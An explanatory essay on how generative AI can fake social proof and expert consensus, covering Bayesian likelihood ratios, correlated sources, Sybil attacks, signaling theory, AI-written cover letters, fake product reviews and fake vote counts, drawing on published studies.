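# How generative AI can counterfeit social proof and expert consensus, and which credibility cues could survive

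## How popularity and expert agreement work as evidence

Social proof is evidence drawn from what other people appear to choose, say or approve. Diners rely on it when they pass an empty restaurant and enter a full one, as do shoppers who sort products by star rating and readers who look at the comments before judging an article. The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularized the term in his 1984 book *Influence*. Expert agreement works in much the same way, except that the people who agree know more about the subject than the person who follows them. Most people who trust a vaccine have never read a trial report and rely instead on agreement among doctors who have.

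Readers seldom see other people's judgments directly. Instead, they infer quality or truth from cues, which are visible signs such as star ratings or citations. Until recently, most cues took a little work to produce, because a person had to write the review, post the comment or look up the reference. Generative AI now does much of this work for almost nothing, especially large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained to produce and interpret text. One operator can use them to write in thousands of styles under thousands of names. This creates a synthetic consensus, which is apparent agreement among many voices that seem independent but that one operator controls. How much harm this does depends on how much readers could learn from the cues in the first place, which can be estimated roughly with simple probability.

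### Why people follow cues

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken proposed the heuristic-systematic model in 1980. As Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) summarize it in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, their paper on fake reviews, people can process a message in two ways. They can work through it systematically, checking whether it is consistent and who wrote it. Or they can use a credibility heuristic, a mental shortcut in which they judge the message by its cues instead of its content: how authoritative the source looks, how long the message is, and how many people seem to agree. People can do both at once, and the shortcut is usually faster.

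Later researchers catalogued the shortcuts people use online. In 2008, the communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar described a bandwagon heuristic (if many others like something, it is probably good) and an authority heuristic (if an expert or official body backs something, it is probably right). Miriam Metzger and Andrew Flanagin found that people also rely on endorsements and a site's reputation. They also describe what Meng and colleagues call the self-confirmation heuristic, in which people believe what fits their opinions and dismiss what doesn't, however well argued it is.

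Unlike self-confirmation, which has little to do with truth, following the crowd often leads to accurate judgments. A shopper cannot test forty vacuum cleaners for two years each, but the owners of those vacuum cleaners collectively have. A patient who defers to the agreement of specialists will be right more often than one who reasons from scratch. The bandwagon and authority shortcuts are therefore sensible to the extent that popularity and expert agreement accompany good things more often than bad ones.

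### How much one cue is worth

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how much more often a cue appears when a claim is true (or a product good) than when it is false (or the product bad). Bayes' rule then gives the effect of seeing the cue:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(cue | good) / P(cue | bad)

Odds are another way to write a probability. For example, odds of 4 to 1 mean 80%. Suppose 80% of good products and 10% of bad products show some cue, such as an average rating above four and a half stars. The likelihood ratio is 8. A shopper who starts undecided, at even odds, ends at 8 to 1, or 89% confident that the product is good. A more suspicious shopper who thinks only one product in five is good starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 2 to 1, or 67%.

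Now let half of the remaining bad sellers fake the cue. These are half of the 90% who did not have it, so another 45% of bad products acquire it, and the total comes to 55%. The ratio falls to 0.8/0.55, about 1.5, and the undecided shopper should now be only 59% confident. The same arithmetic for other amounts of faking looks like this:

| Share of remaining bad sellers who fake | Bad products showing the cue | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from even odds |
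|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8.0 | 89% |
| 10% | 19% | 4.2 | 81% |
| 50% | 55% | 1.5 | 59% |
| 78% | 80% | 1.0 | 50% |
| All | 100% | 0.8 | 44% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The first fakes weaken a strong cue the most, because few bad products have the cue to begin with and a few fakes can double that small number. Here, the ratio falls by nearly half when one bad seller in ten fakes the cue. At the bottom of the table, the cue counts slightly against a product, but only because the example assumes that good sellers never cheat. In practice, good sellers have a motive to cheat once their rivals do, and if every product shows the cue, the ratio is 1.

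Faking also harms shoppers whether or not they know about it. A shopper who doesn't know still multiplies the odds by 8, and feels 89% sure when 59% is the right figure. A shopper who does know isn't fooled, but loses nearly all the information the cue used to provide, and honest sellers lose a way to stand out. A fall in trust therefore doesn't prove that shoppers have escaped the problem.

### Counting voices that are not independent

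Social proof usually combines several cues, and its strength comes from their number. When the sources are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three reviews with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 8, and ten have a combined ratio of more than 1,000. The ratios multiply only if each reviewer reached a verdict separately, so three copies of one review still have a combined ratio of 2.

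Most real crowds lie somewhere between. The effective number of sources is how many independent sources a set of partly dependent ones is worth, and for *n* sources whose errors have an average correlation of ρ it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each source has an error variance of σ², the average of *n* independent sources has a variance of σ²/n. If the sources' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the number of independent sources whose average would be equally accurate. It equals *n* when ρ is 0 and falls to 1 when ρ is 1, however large the crowd.

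Even a small correlation greatly reduces how much evidence many voices provide. With ρ = 0.1, ten voices are worth about five independent ones, a hundred are worth about nine, and a thousand are worth about ten. The formula has a ceiling of 1/ρ, so adding more voices would never take the total past ten. A reader who counts a thousand approving comments as a thousand pieces of evidence is therefore off by a factor of about a hundred, even if every commenter is real and honest and the correlation arises only because they all read the same article beforehand.

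The formula also overstates the value of fake voices as evidence. It assumes that errors scatter around the truth, so that averaging removes some of them. Voices controlled by one operator all lean the way the operator wants, and averaging does not remove that shared bias. Together they count as one source at most, and that source has a reason to mislead.

Computer scientists call one actor posing as many separate participants a Sybil attack, a term from a 2002 paper by John Douceur on computer networks without a central authority. Several genuine publishers who copy one source also provide only one source of evidence, but Boots (2026) points out in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* that copying alone does not make them a Sybil attack. In a well-known example, 80% of 45 blogs that denied climate science cited a single site, Polar Bear Science, whose owner had published no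 original research on the subject. The bloggers may all have been distinct and sincere people, so a check that each account belongs to a different human could have passed every one of them, even though readers were seeing one source repeated.

### Crowds that copy themselves

People can produce this sort of dependence without any deception. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described informational cascades, in which people who choose one after another sensibly ignore their own information and follow those ahead of them.

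Suppose people choose in turn between two products. Each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier choices but not the hints behind them, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. The first person follows their hint. If the second picks the same product, the third should too, even if their own hint favors the other one, because two matching choices favor the product by about 3 to 1 and one contrary hint counts against it by only 2.3 to 1. The fourth person can work out that the third would have followed regardless of their hint, so the third choice adds no evidence. That leaves the fourth person, and everyone after them, in the same position as the third.

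With these numbers, the crowd settles on the worse product about a quarter of the time, which is hardly better than one person acting alone, who is wrong 30% of the time. If a hundred people had voted in secret, each on a private hint, the majority would have been wrong less than once in ten thousand. Boots, citing the 1992 paper, notes that converging like this need not be irrational. But a thousand purchases made this way hold about as much information as the first two or three, so false choices placed at the start can sway the outcome more than a much larger number placed later. Real buyers then follow those early choices without having to be paid.

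A careful reader could correct for all this by asking where each voice got its opinion, but experiments suggest that people do so only partly. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) gave 177 students comments from a supposed focus group of five New Jersey homeowners on whether the state should preserve open space. Some students read one comment in favor, some read three comments from three people, and some read the same three comments all attributed to one man. The students then estimated how far the whole group supported the idea, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average estimate was 4.66 after one comment, 6.22 after three comments from three people, and 5.43 after three comments from one man. Two more comments from the same person therefore raised the estimate about half as much as comments from two additional people.

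The pattern was the same among the 137 students who correctly recalled how many people had spoken, so bad memory does not explain it. Weaver and colleagues propose that an opinion people have met several times feels familiar and comes to mind easily, and that people take this ease as a sign that the opinion is common. In a second experiment, students read comments on whether the music company Napster should hire a chief executive from outside. Their estimate of how common the opinion was came to 6.05 when one employee made three points, 5.60 when three employees commented, and 4.15 when one employee made a single comment. Both experiments measured what students thought other people believed, not whether the students changed their own views.

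Research on belief itself has given mixed results. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had participants read news articles that supported a claim, such as that a tax policy would help the economy. Participants were equally confident in the claim whether the articles drew on different experts or all drew on the same one. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues suspected that this was partly because such studies stop after three or four repetitions. In 2025, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, they showed people up to ten mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. The first few supporting posts raised confidence about equally whether they named different experts or the same one. Later posts raised it further only when they named different experts. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave the same pattern.

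These results are more encouraging than those of the earlier studies, but the posts in these experiments named the expert, so anyone who paid attention could see that it was the same person each time. Connor Desai and colleagues also report that in earlier work people favored independent sources only when the experimenters strongly emphasized the independence, and that in another study only 23% of participants consistently preferred them. Someone running a Sybil attack puts a different name on every copy, so readers have no sign that the copies share a source. Their sensible habit of giving more weight to separate voices then helps the attacker.

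### What keeps a signal honest

Cues can carry information even when people have good reason to fake them. The standard explanation comes from the economist Michael Spence, who in 1973 asked why employers pay more for a degree even if its holder learned nothing useful on the course. His answer was that a signal is informative when sending it costs low-quality senders more than they gain from it, but costs high-quality senders less than they gain. Suppose a degree is worth $100,000 in extra wages, and getting it costs an able student $60,000 in fees and effort but a weak student $120,000. Only the able student will get the degree, and nobody has to enforce this. In terms of the likelihood ratio, Spence's condition keeps P(cue | bad) small.

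Sending a signal can take money, time, skill, or a risk of getting caught. The signal is useful evidence when sending it is harder for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) presents a model in which AI saves effort for all applicants but saves more for weaker ones, so the gap between weaker and stronger applicants narrows.

A signal can survive this but become more expensive to send. Suppose being seen as able is worth $100 to an applicant, and each extra degree of polish on an application costs a weak applicant $10 and an able one $5. Ten degrees are enough to deter the weak applicant, and they cost the able one $50. If AI lowers the costs to $2 and $1.80, deterring the weak applicant takes fifty degrees. Employers can still tell the two apart, but the able applicant now pays $90. Vaccari shows that the cost of this extra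 signaling can exceed what the AI saves. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, reach a related result for early careers. When weaker workers buy AI output, the standard rises, and unless the AI is very cheap, the strongest workers work harder than they did before it existed. In a version of their model where workers can also sell their output and AI is abundant, what a worker submits no longer depends on that worker's effort.

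The standard cannot always rise, because a cover letter can be only so well tailored and a product cannot have more than five stars. Once bad senders can easily reach the maximum, good ones can no longer stand out. Follower counts have no maximum, so they would probably inflate instead. Where good senders cannot stand out by scoring higher, they need a different kind of evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as Vaccari's example of a supervised work trial.

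### Cover letters after ChatGPT

The best measured case of a signal losing its value comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small tasks and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added a button that writes the proposal for the applicant. Employers could not see which applicants had used it.

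To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, the authors had an LLM grade it on nine points, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job post. They set the tailoring scores to zero when the text was a near copy of the applicant's other proposals. They also used click records to measure effort as the time between opening the job post and applying.

Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, a proposal one standard deviation better than average raised an applicant's chances as much as a price cut of $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, the figure was $14.85. Click data help explain the drop: in the early period, applicants who spent longer wrote better-fitted proposals and were also more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, proposal scores varied more than before but no longer predicted a good result. Effort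 still did, but employers cannot see effort, and among proposals written with the site's tool, more effort was associated with a *lower* score.

Applicants originally spent only about a minute and a half on average, and more than three quarters spent under two minutes. A signal that takes so little effort can still carry information, so saving even a small amount of work can destroy it.

Galdin and Silbert also report that, in a market without informative proposals, the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures, which press accounts tend to lead with, come from a simulation, and nobody has observed a shift of that size. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the written signal altogether.

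Their before-and-after comparison is limited because other things changed too. For example, the average number of applications per job more than doubled. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) comes closer to isolating the cause by looking at the months around the launch of the site's writing tool, using 5.8 million applications and a simpler measure based on shared keywords. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The drop appeared within the first month and was larger among employers who had hired recently and knew the market. It also affected letters written without the tool. We would expect this from the likelihood ratio, because employers who cannot tell which letters were written with the tool have to discount them all. Yet the researchers found no change in how many people employers hired, how many jobs were completed, or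 what employers paid.

In other settings the effect is smaller, and sometimes it is reversed. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) estimate from experiments on hiring and startup investing that giving applicants ChatGPT made employers and investors 4–9% less accurate at identifying the good ones. It made them more accurate for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, presumably because the old signal had partly measured fluency in English and AI removed that noise. Two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026) found that LLMs improved weak applicants' letters the most but did not get them more interviews, because the gains were in standard passages recruiters pay little attention to.

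Reviews, comment counts and expert endorsements can lose their value through the same mechanism as cover letters, and just as quickly. But a cover letter is a known person's description of themselves, and writing it took nearly all the effort. A fake review has to appear to come from someone else, so the faker also needs an account, perhaps a purchase, and some way to avoid detection. Easily generated text provides none of these, so social proof should hold up better in that respect. It should do worse in another, because readers often can't check their judgments. Employers on Freelancer.com see how their hires turn out and adjust, but someone who reads two hundred comments on a tax proposal never finds out which were real, and may go on for years multiplying the odds by 8 as if they all were.

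Cui and colleagues found that as the letters lost their value, the correlation between an employer's reply and the applicant's reputation score on the site rose by 22%. That score depends largely on the number and quality of reviews from past clients. Employers gave more weight to what other people appeared to say about applicants once AI made it easy for applicants to speak well of themselves.

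## Fake product reviews and their effect on buyers

The reviews behind a reputation score combine several cues, and AI has made some of them much cheaper to fake than others.

### What a review page tells a shopper

A typical product page shows an average star rating, the number of ratings, written reviews, and some information about each reviewer, such as their earlier reviews or a label confirming that they bought the product.

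The average is the quickest of these to read. How easily fakes move it depends on how many ratings the product already has. If there are *n* ratings with an average of *r* stars, lifting the average to *t* takes this many five-star fakes:

n(t − r) / (5 − t)

Raising a product's average from 4.0 to 4.5 stars takes ten fake five-star ratings if it has ten ratings, and a thousand if it has a thousand. A high average is therefore more credible when many ratings support it. Lowering a rival's average takes fewer fakes, because a one-star rating is much further from a typical average than a five-star rating is. With a thousand ratings, 167 one-star fakes are enough to lower an average from 4.5 to 4.0. These figures assume a plain average, and sites that weight some ratings more than others will get different results.

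A review's text gives details that the average rating leaves out, such as that the headphones start to hurt after an hour. It is usually brief, averaging 30 words in Meng and colleagues' sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods. An LLM can write a review of that length in a second or two, in any major language, for much less than a cent. Pictures have also become cheap to produce. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) reports that Ireland's consumer watchdog has seen a sharp rise in advertisements for sites posing as local shops, many of which use AI-generated product images and fake customer video testimonials.

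The remaining cues are harder to produce. Each extra rating needs an account to post it. A long reviewing history needs an account that has existed for a while, even if an LLM wrote everything in it. For a confirmed purchase, someone has to buy the product. How much AI helps a faker therefore depends on which cues a site requires.

### The market for paid reviews

Before LLMs, sellers who wanted fake reviews often recruited people to write them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) describes how this worked on Amazon. The researchers had assistants join private Facebook groups where sellers looked for reviewers. On an average day they found about 23 such groups, each with about 16,000 members and more than 500 new review requests, though many people probably belonged to several. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon appeared.

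A recruit buys the product, leaves a five-star review, and gets the price back through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, averaging $6.24. Sellers wanted reviewers in the United States who had reviewed other things. The recruit therefore supplies an account, a history and a purchase, and Amazon's label saying the reviewer bought the product is accurate.

Most of what a seller pays for one of these reviews is the cost of the product. Using an LLM to write the text would save the recruit a few minutes, but the seller would still have to give the product away. The market has also continued since ChatGPT's release. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers still soliciting five-star reviews on Facebook in return for free products or commissions, alongside specialized websites that coordinate people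 or bots. Sellers would have less reason to keep recruiting if what they had lacked was good prose.

AI probably saves fakers more of their work on sites that accept a review from anyone with an account, because they don't need to buy anything and writing makes up more of the work. Google Maps is one such site, and Osborne mentions reports of Canadian professional practices paying for Google reviews.

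Whether a site requires a purchase also affects attacks on competitors. The sellers that He and colleagues studied bought positive reviews of their own products but not negative reviews of their rivals' products, even though a negative review changes an average rating more. The 2020 draft of their paper attributes this to cost. A seller who refunds a reviewer for buying its own product gets the sale price back as revenue, but a seller who pays someone to buy and criticize a rival's product gives the full price to the rival. On a site that doesn't require a purchase, an attacker avoids this cost.

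Fake negative reviews can also backfire. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026) found that they pushed the targeted apps higher up the charts on Apple's App Store. This may be because a ranking system treats any burst of reviews as a sign of interest.

### Can readers tell?

Machine-written reviews could fool people well before ChatGPT. In 2017, Yuanshun Yao and colleagues at the University of Chicago trained a neural network on Yelp reviews and found that readers struggled to identify the reviews it generated and rated them as useful. In 2024, Balázs Kovács ran a similar test with GPT-4 and paid participants for correct answers. Participants often mistook human reviews for AI-written ones, and made the opposite error even more often.

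In the most detailed test, Meng and colleagues took 25 Amazon reviews written by people and had OpenAI's o1 model write another 25, with instructions based on how real reviews vary in length, tone and spelling. They recruited 300 UK adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and analyzed the 288 complete responses. Each participant imagined working in Amazon's quality department and judged all 50 reviews, one at a time, as human-written or AI-generated.

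Readers were right 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They caught 35.8% of the AI reviews and wrongly flagged 34.2% of the human ones. The ratio of these two rates, 1.05, is the likelihood ratio of a reader's suspicion. If one review in ten on a page is AI-written and a reader with this level of skill suspects a particular review, the chance that it is AI-written rises from 10% to about 10.4%.

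Participants rated their confidence at 67 out of 100 on average, but those who were more confident or took longer were no more accurate. Experience with LLMs didn't help either. Younger people did slightly better than older people. Accuracy rose slowly during the task, without feedback, but leveled off at around 51.5%.

Participants were suspicious of praise whoever had written it. When a review gave a high rating, they were more likely to catch it if it was AI-written, but also more likely to reject it if it was human-written. This suspicion is somewhat reasonable, since most of the fakes that sellers buy are positive, but it makes fake criticism easier to believe. Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow (2025) found the same weakness in *Genuine or Fake?*, a smaller study in which 151 consumers made 906 judgments. The consumers were right 53.2% of the time overall and did especially badly on negative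 AI reviews.

People are suspicious of praise, but they still generally tend to believe reviews. Participants in the study by Meng and colleagues judged about 65% of the reviews to be human, although only half were. Dezhi Yin, Samuel Bond and Han Zhang ran five experiments between 2018 and 2023 in which people sorted reviews into real and fake. They also found a "truth bias", a tendency to assume a statement is true unless there is strong evidence against it (University of South Florida, 2025). All these participants knew that some of the reviews were fake, and looking for them was their only task. Shoppers have other things on their minds and would probably notice less.

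Meng and colleagues then gave the same 50 reviews to seven LLMs, three times each. The models' accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%. On average, they flagged only 9% of the AI reviews but about one in six of the human ones, so a review they called fake was less likely to be AI-written than one they called human. Grok-3 classified every review as human, and o1 did so for nearly all of them, including those it had written. The models tended to classify long, detailed reviews as human, which made them more accurate on the human reviews and less accurate on the AI ones.

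The seven models date from early 2025, and nobody had trained them for the task, so their result is weak evidence about purpose-built detectors or current models. The models that write the fakes have also improved since then. The human result probably generalizes better, because 30 words of casual text hold few clues however carefully someone reads them. But it rests on only 25 AI reviews, all written by one model from one set of instructions, and a careless faker would write worse ones.

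### AI-written reviews and fake reviews

In these experiments, "real" meant that a person wrote the review and "fake" meant that a machine did. Shoppers use these words differently. The UK government's 2023 research, which Meng and colleagues cite, defined a fake review as one that does not reflect a genuine experience of the product and is meant to mislead, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote it.

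A review can be honest even when AI wrote most of it. For example, a customer who has used a stroller for six months and found that the brake sticks might ask ChatGPT to turn rough notes into two clear paragraphs. The paid Facebook recruit who typed five-star praise for an unopened box wrote a fake review without AI. A perfect detector of AI text would flag the honest customer's review and pass the recruit's. It would do the most harm to people writing in a second language, who have the most reason to ask for help. Shoppers may also benefit from that help, as employers did with applicants from non-English-speaking countries in the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues.

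Now that LLMs can polish reviews, though, a carefully written review no longer suggests that its author took much trouble, and the same is true of a tailored cover letter. An LLM may also add details that the customer never mentioned or make mild approval sound like enthusiasm, and the review is then no longer an honest report of what the customer found.

This distinction also affects how to interpret the detection studies. The human-written reviews that Meng and colleagues used came from Amazon, where sellers were buying reviews, so a few may have been paid for. A participant who called one of those fake would have been right from a shopper's point of view, but the study would have counted the answer as an error.

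Other reviews mislead without being fake in the usual sense. He et al. separate fake reviews from "incentivized" ones, where the reviewer gets a free or discounted product but may say anything about it and usually discloses the arrangement. Temple University's *Can online reviews be trusted?* (2026) adds joke reviews and review bombing, in which crowds post ratings to make a point. These crowds may be real and sincere, but buyers can learn little about the product from their ratings.

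### Do fake reviews change what people buy?

Detection scores can't show how much harm fake reviews do, so measuring that harm requires looking at purchases. Shoppers who don't detect a fake review may still skim past it or rely on price and brand, and a review that many shoppers recognize as fake may still persuade the rest.

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, followed about 1,500 Amazon products before and after their sellers began recruiting reviewers. The number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then began to fall within two weeks. Weekly sales rose from around 16 units to roughly 20. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results and stayed there for weeks. The higher ranking affects even shoppers who never read a review, because ratings and review counts probably influence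 which products they see first.

These comparisons alone don't prove that the reviews caused the sales, because many sellers also cut their prices and advertised more at the same time. But in March 2020 Amazon deleted reviews at a much higher rate than usual, and some sellers happened to have recruited reviewers just before or during the purge. These sellers had behaved like the others but got little or no boost in ratings, so they serve as a comparison group. Products that kept their fake reviews improved their sales rank (their position among Amazon's best sellers) by about 16% compared with this group.

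Fake reviews might do no harm if sellers of good products bought most of them as a form of promotion. Some economists have shown that this is possible in theory. He et al. tested it by tracking products after their sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers. Weekly ratings fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 within eight weeks, the share of one-star reviews rose, and sales dropped. The pattern was strongest for new products, whose sellers would have had the best reason to buy a few early reviews. This suggests that many buyers got a worse product than they expected.

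Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports on George Mason University research that suggests businesses can damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust by using fake praise. The one-star reviews on Amazon are consistent with this. It is less clear whether the risk deters anyone, because the gain comes before the damage. The risk also matters most to businesses with an established reputation, and almost none of the sellers buying reviews in the Facebook groups were well-known brands.

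Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews on the products in the study, and the deletions seemed well targeted. But they came more than 100 days late on average, after the sellers had already made the extra sales.

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 10,000 UK adults chose headphones, a dashboard camera or a cordless vacuum cleaner from a site that looked like Amazon. Participants had a chance of winning the product they chose, which gave them a reason to choose well. Each category contained five products at the same price. The consumer group Which? had tested all five and named one a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but participants did not see these verdicts.

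With honest ratings and reviews, about one person in ten picked the Don't Buy product. Inflating its rating to 4.8 stars added 5.8 percentage points, and fake written praise added about 6 more, bringing the total to roughly 22%. Random choice among the five products would select the worst one 20% of the time, so the fake ratings and reviews left people no better than chance at avoiding it. Part of the rating's effect may have come from position, because the site sorted products by rating and the inflated one moved up the page.

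Another group saw much cruder fakes. Some reviewers admitted that the seller had offered them money, and two reviews praised a face cream. The crude fakes worked about as well as the more plausible ones. People in this group were slightly less likely to say they had read the reviews, so many shoppers may never have noticed the face cream.

To price the mistakes, the researchers asked another 1,000 people, who had full information, how much they would pay for each product. By this measure, the stars and text together cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar spent. People who said they distrusted reviews lost less, around 8 cents. Frequent online shoppers were affected more than others, so practice doesn't seem to protect people. Participants had to choose a product, whereas some real shoppers would have left without buying. The 12-cent figure also applies to a page where the worst product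 is the one with fake reviews, so it doesn't mean that fake reviews waste 12% of all online spending.

### What carries over to AI-written reviews

People wrote nearly all the fake reviews in the Amazon study and the UK experiment. Meng and colleagues still list the effect of generative AI on trust and purchases as a question for future research, but the older results allow some inferences.

The crude fakes are the most useful evidence, because if reviews that praise the wrong product can sell a bad vacuum cleaner, an LLM's fluent and relevant reviews should sell it about as well. This suggests that better writing adds little to the effect of each review, so most of the damage from AI is likely to come from fakers posting more reviews in more places, especially where accounts are easy to get. Small businesses with few ratings would suffer most, since a handful of fakes can move their averages.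 Fake criticism is especially worrying because it needs fewer ratings to move an average and readers are worse at spotting it.

In the UK experiment, Akesson and colleagues showed another group a banner warning that some reviews were fake, with tips for spotting them. The banner cut the losses by about 44%, but it may work less well against AI-written reviews. It told people to read the comments instead of relying on stars alone, which is weaker advice if the fake comments are fluent and relevant. People who saw it also paid more attention to brand, which would help against any kind of fake. However, they moved from the worst product to mediocre ones and were no more likely to find the best. Osborne is more pessimistic and says that awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews. A warning beside the product at the moment of choice is perhaps more effective than a general campaign.

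Shoppers may also come to trust all reviews less as AI fakes spread. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) modeled Amazon's market in *Misinformation and Mistrust* to separate the harm of believing fake reviews from the harm of doubting honest ones. Most of the loss to consumers came from believing fakes. Doubt also led to bad purchases, but it weakened the advantage of highly rated products and forced sellers to compete on price, which offset much of that harm. Honest sellers lost sales to dishonest ones in either case.

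Fake reviews can both help and harm a platform. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the same research implies that Amazon's revenue would in theory be highest with many fake reviews that customers believed. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that fakes eventually harm the platform, presumably because customers stop believing them. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a business interest in leaving fake reviews up. Osborne notes that the investigation is still open and has made no finding against the company.

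### How common fake reviews are

Estimates of how many reviews are fake differ widely. In its 2023 research, the UK government concluded that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. An analysis of 720 million Amazon reviews, cited by Akesson and colleagues, classed about 42% as "fake or unreliable", a looser standard. Both estimates date from before, or soon after, most fakers gained access to good LLMs.

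Platforms publish more recent numbers, but only for the reviews they remove. Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses, removed 7.8 million reviews as fake in 2025, according to NewsIreland.EU. That was 11% of the 70 million it received, up from 4.5 million removals in 2024. DIGIT reported that Trustpilot removed nearly 2.2 million of 39 million reviews, or 5.7%, as fake or harmful in 2020. Trustpilot warns that "bad actors" are using AI to scale up their deception.

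The number of removals depends on how many fakes people post, what share of them the platform catches, and how many honest reviews it removes by mistake. A better filter raises the total even if people post the same number of fakes, so a doubling of removals doesn't show that faking has doubled. TechInformed reports that automatic removals at Trustpilot rose by 53% in 2024, and that the company credited its improved systems.

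Trustpilot's 2025 figures are consistent with very different numbers of fake reviews. Suppose its filters caught half of all fakes and wrongly removed 1% of honest reviews. Then 7.8 million removals would mean about 14.5 million fakes, or 21% of all reviews submitted. If the filters instead caught 90% of fakes and wrongly removed 3% of honest reviews, there would have been about 6.6 million fakes, or 9%. Determining which estimate is closer would take an independent check of a random sample of reviews, including those that stayed up. Trustpilot's statement that automated systems catch more than 90% of fakes isn't enough, because the company can only count the fakes it knows about.

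The 11% also describes the reviews that people submitted, so a platform that removed every fake before anyone read it could report the same figure. Some fakes do get through. Which? found a business on Trustpilot with 4.9 stars from 974 reviews, even though the site already carried a warning about the business's misleading behavior. People who had never reviewed any other business left 91% of its five-star ratings.

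## Fake counts of followers, votes, comments and survey answers

Unlike a review, a count of followers or up-votes has no wording for a suspicious reader to examine, and a bought like looks the same as a sincere one. Faking a count has therefore never required good writing, only accounts and software that makes them click. Sellers offered both long before ChatGPT.

### How a number influences people

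A count can influence people directly, as evidence of quality, or indirectly, by affecting where a site ranks an item. Music Lab, the best-known experiment on popularity, gives some idea of both effects.

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this larger group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting from zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

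In one version, the songs appeared in a grid in a different random order for each person, so a song's download count did not affect its position. In the other, they appeared in a single column sorted by downloads, so popular songs also got the best positions. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets an equal share of downloads and close to 1 when one song gets nearly all of them. In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. A song's share also varied more from world to world than between groups of people choosing independently. Both effects were larger when the site sorted songs by popularity. The best songs, as judged by the people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

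Those counts were all real. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*, the experimenters showed people false counts that reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers an explanation. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option can recover even when only a small minority has been choosing it. A fake count is therefore probably most useful to something that is neither very good nor much worse than its rivals.

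Popularity can also affect what people make. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron et al., 2026), participants creating visual patterns made less disruptive changes and were more likely to extend existing patterns when they could see what was popular.

### One false vote

A single fake vote may be enough to make a comment more popular. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) spent five months adding one random vote to some of the new comments on a news site similar to Reddit. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got an up-vote and 1,942 got a down-vote, roughly the ratio in which users cast them, and another 95,290 got no added vote. The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it than an untouched one, and its final score was 25% higher on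 average.

False down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further down-votes but prompted other users to vote the comment back up, and the two reactions canceled out. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the votes did not seem to work by attracting a different kind of voter. At least part of the effect came from the same kinds of people changing their judgments. MIT News reports that the herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news.

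That site listed comments by time, so a higher score did not move a comment up the page. Reddit does rank by score. For several years it published its code, which ordered posts by a formula that amounts to

log₁₀(net votes) + time of posting / 12.5 hours

Going from one vote to ten raised a post as much as going from ten to a hundred, and either increase had the same effect as submitting the post twelve and a half hours later. Nine votes bought at the start therefore raised a post as much as the next ninety.

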